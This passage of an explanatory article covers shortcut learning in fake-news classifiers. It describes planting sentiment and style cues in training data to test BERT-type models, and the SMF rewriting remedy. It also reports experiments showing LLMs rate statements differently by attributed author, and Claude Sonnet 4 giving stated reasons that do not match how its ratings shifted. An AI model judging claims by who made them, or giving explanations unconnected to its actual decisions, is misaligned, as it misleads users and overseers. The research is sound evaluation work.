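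An explainer gives exact Shapley values for such a regression, and Spitale and Germani computed them. These values show, for example, that a high rating for emotional language raised the risk, but not which words in the post produced the rating, because that step happened inside GPT-4o mini. If the rating for a threatening antagonist depends on which politician the post attacks, the explanation will still include only the antagonist rating.

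### Planting a style in the training data

*FakeSpotter* treats emotional language as a sign of misinformation, whereas *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a possible shortcut. Wan, Wu and colleagues planted cues in the data, as others did when testing explainers with made-up tokens, but used writing styles as the cues.

A language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, rewrote texts from 16 datasets to give them a chosen attribute while keeping their content. To plant sentiment, for example, it produced a positive and a negative version of each text. In the training data, the cue then matched the label perfectly:

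| | Fake texts | Real texts |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | negative version | positive version |
| Test | positive version | negative version |

A classifier that judged the claims would do about as well on the test as before, while one that relied entirely on sentiment would get every test text wrong. Three annotators checked samples of the rewritten texts. They nearly always recognised the planted sentiment, tone or vocabulary, and their true-or-false judgements matched the original labels 91% of the time.

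The next table shows the average percentage accuracy over the 16 datasets. DeBERTa is a later model related to BERT, and CATCH is a method designed to keep a classifier from using spurious cues. The researchers prompted the language models Mistral and Llama 3 without training them on the datasets.

| Planted cue | BERT | DeBERTa | CATCH | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
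| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8 | 6.7 | 14.9 | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0 | 6.4 | 16.1 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| Young or old author | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 54.5 | 53.8 |

BERT's accuracy of 9% was far below chance, which means it had learned the cue very well. The author's age had little effect on accuracy because the rewriting had failed. The annotators could not tell the "young" texts from the "old" ones, so there was hardly any cue to learn.

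Wan and colleagues also checked what DeBERTa had learned to detect instead of truth. They ran the version trained with planted sentiment on two ordinary sentiment datasets. Its accuracy there was up to 26.7% higher than before the training, although the training included no sentiment labels. This is stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy because it identifies the cue. A developer could test a real classifier in the same way, by checking whether its fake-news score also separates positive film reviews from negative ones.

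The drop to 9% is a worst case, because no real dataset pairs every fake text with a negative tone, and a platform would not encounter the exact reverse of that pattern. The researchers also kept BERT and DeBERTa frozen and trained only a small network on top of them, whereas most developers fine-tune the whole model.

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues left the texts as people had written them. They sorted the texts by properties such as sentiment and subjective style, then chose training and test sets so that the property's pairing with the label in training was reversed in testing. They trained DeBERTa on these training sets and, for comparison, on random sets of the same size. With style reversed, accuracy fell from 88% to 41% on Twitter16 and from 93% to 86% on PolitiFact's articles, but it rose on three of the 16 datasets. With sentiment reversed, it fell from 90% to 31% on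 PHEME. Fake posts in an atypical style may also be harder to classify for other reasons, so style need not explain the whole drop. Still, sentiment and style clearly can serve as shortcuts in commonly used datasets.

Two of the 16 datasets contain almost no style to learn from. Wan and colleagues built them from quiz-like questions, turning each into a statement with either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. One true statement is "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972." The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing on these, even without a planted cue.

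### SMF: rewriting every text before classification

Since a language model can add a style to a text, Wan and colleagues reasoned that it could also take one away. Their remedy, SMF, rewrites every text before the classifier processes it, both in training and in use. They tried three kinds of rewriting. One paraphrases the text, another summarises it and drops whatever has no bearing on its truth, and the third replaces a particular attribute with a neutral one, for example by making the sentiment neutral. The table shows BERT's average accuracy:

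| Planted cue | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 14.7 | 40.0 | 34.9 |
| Tone | 8.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Author's age | 73.4 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |

The largest improvement in the paper, 838.4%, is also inflated by a low starting point, since the classifier rose from 6.8% to 63.9%. None of the rewritings brought BERT back to the 78.1% it had scored without planted cues. When the planted cue was sentiment, the best result was 40%, which is still worse than guessing, so BERT must have kept using the traces of sentiment left in the summaries. Paraphrasing hardly helped with this cue, presumably because a good paraphrase preserves the sentiment of the original post.

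Rewriting each text twice worked better than rewriting it once. On AntiVax, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, DeBERTa trained with planted sentiment reached 44.8% with neutral versions, 58.0% with summaries, and 69.2% with texts that were neutralised and then summarised. Where the planted cue had not worked, as with the author's age, rewriting lowered BERT's score by about two points.

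SMF needs a language model to process every incoming post, which is expensive for a large platform. The neutral version also requires the developer to know which attribute to neutralise. SMF was designed to address style, so a faithful summary of a post about 5G masts will still mention 5G. Wan and colleagues tested it only against planted cues, so their results don't show how well it would work against cues already in the datasets. Entity replacement could remove names from the summaries, but it would also remove part of the claim.

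### Why the untrained language models did not collapse

Mistral and Llama 3 lost at most about six points in these tests. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that such models rely less on superficial correlations and can capture deeper meaning. The experiment does not support that conclusion, because a model could learn the planted cue only from the training data, where negative texts were always fake, and Mistral and Llama 3 were not trained on that data.

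The language models also had little accuracy to lose. Mistral's accuracy was 53.9%, close to that of random guessing, which no planted cue can affect. The result shows that a planted pairing in one dataset does not harm a model that never trains on that dataset, but the model may still have learned other shortcuts from the text used to build it.

Both are small models from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from their scores how well the leading models of 2026 detect misinformation. The best recent evidence on shortcuts comes from a different kind of test, in which researchers change only the person or organisation named as a text's author.

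### The same statement under different names

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models each write 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in all. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from Mistral. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 100% under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The prompt either gave no source or attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

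When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for nearly all combinations of models. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered average agreement in all four models, including by 6 points in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. On international politics, the drop was 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. In one example, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China.

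A general bias against Chinese people would not explain the whole pattern. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare at 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". In both examples, the model's explanation was that the statement did not fit its supposed author or the author's country. The ratings seem to mix up whether a statement is reasonable with whether such a person would make it.

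Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered test of this idea with newer models. It used six short policy arguments, each under the names of two organisations, and asked for a rating of the argument's strength between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave these average ratings to two arguments about AI policy in the United States:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans | Difference |
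|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The first difference minus the second is −0.301, so the effect of the name depends on the text under it. The result would be near zero if the model marked down CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, about equally on both texts, or if one argument were simply better and both organisations gained equally from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed differences of this kind larger than 0.05, so the effect evidently persists in newer models. The older GPT-4o stayed below 0.05 on every pair, but Loi warns that a small difference does not prove that a model ignores sources.

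*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with politicians' names. The researchers took 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, removed the leaders' and parties' names, and presented each post anonymously and under each of the three leaders' names. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b played 791 invented citizens and rated the posts −1 (reject), 0 (neutral) or +1 (support). Compared with the anonymous versions, support fell by 0.10 each for Pedro Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 for Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party VOX. Invented citizens on the left reacted least against Sánchez's name, and those on the right least against Feijóo's.

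### Agreement is not a verdict on truth

None of these three experiments measured judgments of whether a statement was true. The first measured agreement, often with opinions that are neither true nor false, and Loi's measured the strength of arguments. The Spanish ratings are even further from fact-checking, because the model was instructed to react as a particular citizen would. A model could give a post by Abascal a lower support rating and still reach the same verdict on whether the unemployment figure in it is correct.

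*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports language models' verdicts on whether political statements are true. Its prompts gave a statement alone, with the speaker's name, with the speaker's party, or with both. GPT-4 and Gemini became slightly more accurate with information about the speaker, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did best with the statement alone. But the prompts used only the real speakers' names, so a model might gain accuracy by learning that fact-checkers often rate a certain politician's statements false. This shortcut would look like an improvement but would give the wrong verdict when that politician said something true.

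Using a speaker's record can be reasonable, as Loi argues. Suppose that fact-checkers found 70% of politician A's statements false and 40% of politician B's. If a model has no other evidence, it can reasonably assign probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40 that a new statement is false. If the model also has official statistics that support the statement and lower the logit for "false" by 4, the probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.01, and the name hardly matters. A model would be at fault if the name still had a large effect despite good evidence. The record is also a worse guide than it looks, because fact-checkers choose doubtful statements to check.

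Some fact-checking prompts include the speaker by design. The prompt in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) puts the "statement originator" above the claim and asks for one of six ratings from "true" to "pants on fire", or "not enough information". A simple test would be to run the same claims through such a prompt with the names swapped and count how many ratings change.

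### Why a written reason is not an attribution

LIME and SHAP test a classifier on altered texts. A language model's written explanation of its verdict is not a substitute for these tests, because the model generates it without checking whether the verdict would have been different without a particular cue, such as a name.

Loi's earlier exploratory tests show that a model's stated reasons can be only loosely connected to its ratings. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt when the argument supposedly came from a Social Democrat, explaining that the position did not fit the party. In another, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit when the supposed author was Christian Lindner, a well-known defender of the limit, because his change of mind made the argument more credible. An unexpected author lowered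 one rating and raised the other. In a third conversation, the model wrote that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, but in a fourth, after its ratings had varied by 0.40, it called this a reminder of how important it is to consider the source.

The reasons a model gives for its ratings are still useful as clues. Germani and Spitale's examples suggested that the fit between author and opinion mattered, and Loi then built an experiment around that idea. But even when an author's name has shifted a rating by three points, the model can give a sensible reason about evidence, and its wording won't reveal the name's effect.

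Swapping the name measures the shift directly, regardless of what the model writes about it. It also works on systems that return only a score, and it needs far fewer runs than LIME. The press release that the German science news service idw published on Germani and Spitale's study similarly advises users to run a question with and without the source and see whether the answer changes. A single changed answer proves little, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A developer should therefore run each version several times and count only the changes that exceed this variation.

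A test that changes the speaker's name should use statements whose truth does not depend on the speaker, such as "Unemployment fell last year". "My government cut unemployment" becomes a different claim under another name. Each name should also be plausible for the statement, because otherwise a changed verdict could be due to the mismatch rather than the politician. Yeste and colleagues estimated that 46% of their posts did not fit at least one of the three leaders, for example because the post spoke for the government. Adding an invented name helps to separate the effect of a particular politician from the effect of naming anyone.
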